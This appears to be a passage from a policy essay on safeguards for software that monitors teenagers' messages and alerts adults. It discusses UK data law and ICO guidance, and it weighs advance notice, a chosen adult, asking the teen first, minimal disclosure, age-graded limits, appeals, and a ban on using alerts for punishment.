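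The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now requires online services that children are likely to use to consider how best to protect and support them, and to recognise that children's needs differ by age. The regulator, the ICO, published new guidance on 15 May 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*. Under the guidance, organisations shouldn't share a child's data without a compelling reason. The ICO thinks that services which follow the code will probably meet the Act's new duty. It hasn't yet revised the code, but it is preparing a separate code on AI and expects to write another on educational technology, which could matter a great deal for monitoring in schools. In September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

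The Act also made it easier to share information to protect someone. Organisations often have to weigh their reasons for using personal data against the person's rights. ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* explains that they can now skip this weighing for certain purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, though they must still show that using the data is necessary. One of these purposes is safeguarding vulnerable people. ICO's *Safeguarding condition* points out that withholding information can sometimes do more harm than sharing it. *UK ICO Publishes Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest Basis*, from the law firm Hunton, notes that this purpose covers children, and that organisations must notify people and let them object.

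This should reassure a school or company that hesitates to report a real danger because it fears breaking privacy law. But because the organisation no longer has to weigh the child's rights under this rule, much depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. Alerting a parent who will hurt a child can hardly be necessary for her safety, and the regulator should say so plainly in its next guidance.

### Do the safeguards work?

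#### Notice in advance

Telling teenagers what the software looks for and who will find out is the safeguard with the fewest drawbacks. It avoids deceiving them and lets them choose what to write. A vague notice such as "We may share information to keep you safe" is nearly useless because it leaves them guessing. A useful notice would name the dangers that trigger an alert, such as a suicide plan or blackmail, and the person who receives it. It would also list things that never trigger one, such as being gay or having had sex.

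Telling teenagers that their messages are monitored does make some risks harder to detect. If Dana mentions the monitoring app to Kit, he will suggest moving to a messaging app that it can't read. Some suicidal teenagers will also write less. Secret monitoring might catch a few of these cases, but only until teenagers discovered it.

Letting teenagers help write the rules is better still. VoiceBox cites University of Wisconsin research in which teenagers who felt they had a voice in their family's digital rules reported more trust in their parents. Trusting families may be more likely to consult their children, so the finding doesn't prove that consultation creates trust, but consulting them is fair and takes little effort.

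#### An adult the teenager has chosen

Letting the teenager choose the adult usually raises B and lowers C, because teenagers tend to know which adults will shout. This may exclude parents less often than they fear. In *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, 12 adolescents confided distressing things most often to their mothers, ahead of friends, psychologists and fathers. The sample is tiny, but it would be surprising if most teenagers with kind mothers chose somebody else.

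The weakness is that the chosen adult may not be able to act. An aunt 200 miles away can talk to a suicidal boy on the phone, but she can't lock away the pills in his bathroom. If the danger requires someone in the house, she should be able to bring in a parent she believes is safe. If the parents are the danger, she will need to contact a child protection agency, as the GMC tells doctors to do when they suspect abuse.

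#### Asking the teenager first

Asking the teenager first is worthwhile only when the answer could change the decision to tell an adult. In an invented example, 30 of 100 flagged teenagers are in danger. When asked, 60 of the 70 who are not in danger explain the misunderstanding, but six of the 30 who are in danger say that nothing is wrong. Of the 66 who say they are fine, six (9%) are in danger, compared with 24 of the other 34 (71%).

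If the threshold for an alert is a 50% chance that the risk is real, asking the teenager first prevents most false alerts. The software would tell an adult about 34 teenagers instead of 100, and 24 of those alerts would be right. But for the boy facing extortion, the threshold is 5%. Even if he denied it, the chance would still be 9%, so asking him would only delay the alert.

This supports the GMC's advice not to ask for consent after deciding to disclose. Asking is a pretence if the answer won't change the decision, and a teenager who says no will feel cheated. It is more honest to tell him that his parents are about to get a message, why, and what it will say. He may want to talk to them first. The main exception is when a warning would give someone time to hurt himself or let an abuser destroy evidence.

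#### The least detail

The GMC tells doctors to disclose only the minimum necessary. Like a school counsellor's call home, an alert can follow this rule by giving the urgency of the danger and what to do, without quoting the messages.

But a vague alert will lead some parents to imagine the worst and demand to see the phone, and the teenager then loses more privacy than she would have through a precise alert. The company should therefore let the recipient speak to a trained person who can explain a little more if necessary. It should also be careful about where an alert appears, because a message to a mother's email account may open on a tablet that the whole family uses. Doctors have a similar problem with online medical records, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) has issued recommendations on keeping teenagers' electronic records confidential.

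The company can also collect less data. Ma and colleagues recommend that software read only the parts of a conversation it needs, analyse them on the device and delete them afterwards. This also protects the friend the teenager is messaging, though software that reads less may be worse at distinguishing jokes from threats.

#### Limits that loosen with age

Nearly everyone agrees that a 17-year-old should have more privacy than a 13-year-old, but rules often don't reflect this. Under the British code, services should explain to parents of younger children that their child's expectation of privacy will grow, yet the code's recommendations for ages 13 to 15 and for ages 16 and 17 are identical. The ICO also wants parental controls to end automatically at 18, so a service could follow all of this guidance and still treat a teenager the same way from 13 until 18.

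Fixed ages can also cause problems. In Sweden, parents lose access to a child's online medical records when the child turns 13, but the child normally gets access only at 16. *Perspectives on Swedish Regulations for Online Record Access Among Adolescents* surveyed adolescents with serious health issues and their parents about this gap. It found that 91% of the parents disliked the gap, and that 20 of the 31 adolescents wanted their parents to be able to read the records after they turned 13. Seriously ill teenagers may need their parents more than others do, but the survey still shows that some teenagers want a parent involved, and a rule should let them say so.

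Software can't assess Gillick competence, so it will have to rely partly on age. It should alert adults about fewer subjects as the teenager gets older, but keep alerts about threats to life. At 13, repeated contact from an unknown adult might be enough reason to tell a parent. At 17, the software could warn just the teenager about that contact and alert a parent only about blackmail or a suicide plan, since blackmail can lead to death as easily at 17 as at 13.

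#### A way to contest a flag

Contesting a flag is most useful before an adult is told, because a later appeal cannot undo the disclosure. For unclear messages, Ma and colleagues suggest asking the teenager a short question, such as "Is this teasing or bullying?" The answer could prevent a false alarm.

A teenager shouldn't always have the final say on whether a flag is wrong, because a girl who is being groomed may sincerely insist that it is. A teenager should be able to dismiss a flag about rude language on her own, but a trained person should check when she dismisses one about an adult asking for pictures.

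Later appeals can still remove a false flag from a school's files and show the company what its software gets wrong. The UN Committee wants complaint procedures to be free, confidential and easy for children to use. The person who hears the complaint shouldn't be the one who acted on the alert. Otherwise, a student would have to ask the principal who called her in to admit that he was wrong.

#### No punishment

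A school that uses safety alerts to punish teenagers gives them a strong reason to hide what it wants to know. When children bully or exploit others online, the UN Committee wants governments to take preventive, safeguarding and restorative approaches whenever possible. It also wants organisations to use children's data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Both principles support a ban on using safety alerts for discipline.

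An absolute ban on punishing students over flagged messages would go too far. If software flags a boy's repeated threats to a girl in his class, the school has to protect her, and that may mean moving him to another class, which he will experience as a punishment. Where the law requires schools to report threats to the police, a school also can't promise that a flagged message will have no consequences. But it can promise not to punish anyone for swearing, drinking or a tasteless joke that the software found while scanning for suicide plans.

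A promise like this is easy to break, because a principal who has read about a party can't forget it when he next decides whether to suspend someone. The best protection is to send alerts to a counsellor who has no power to discipline anyone, and to let her pass on only what the school needs to keep people safe. A company can't stop a father from taking away his daughter's phone, but it can at least tell him in the alert that she is not to blame for being a victim.
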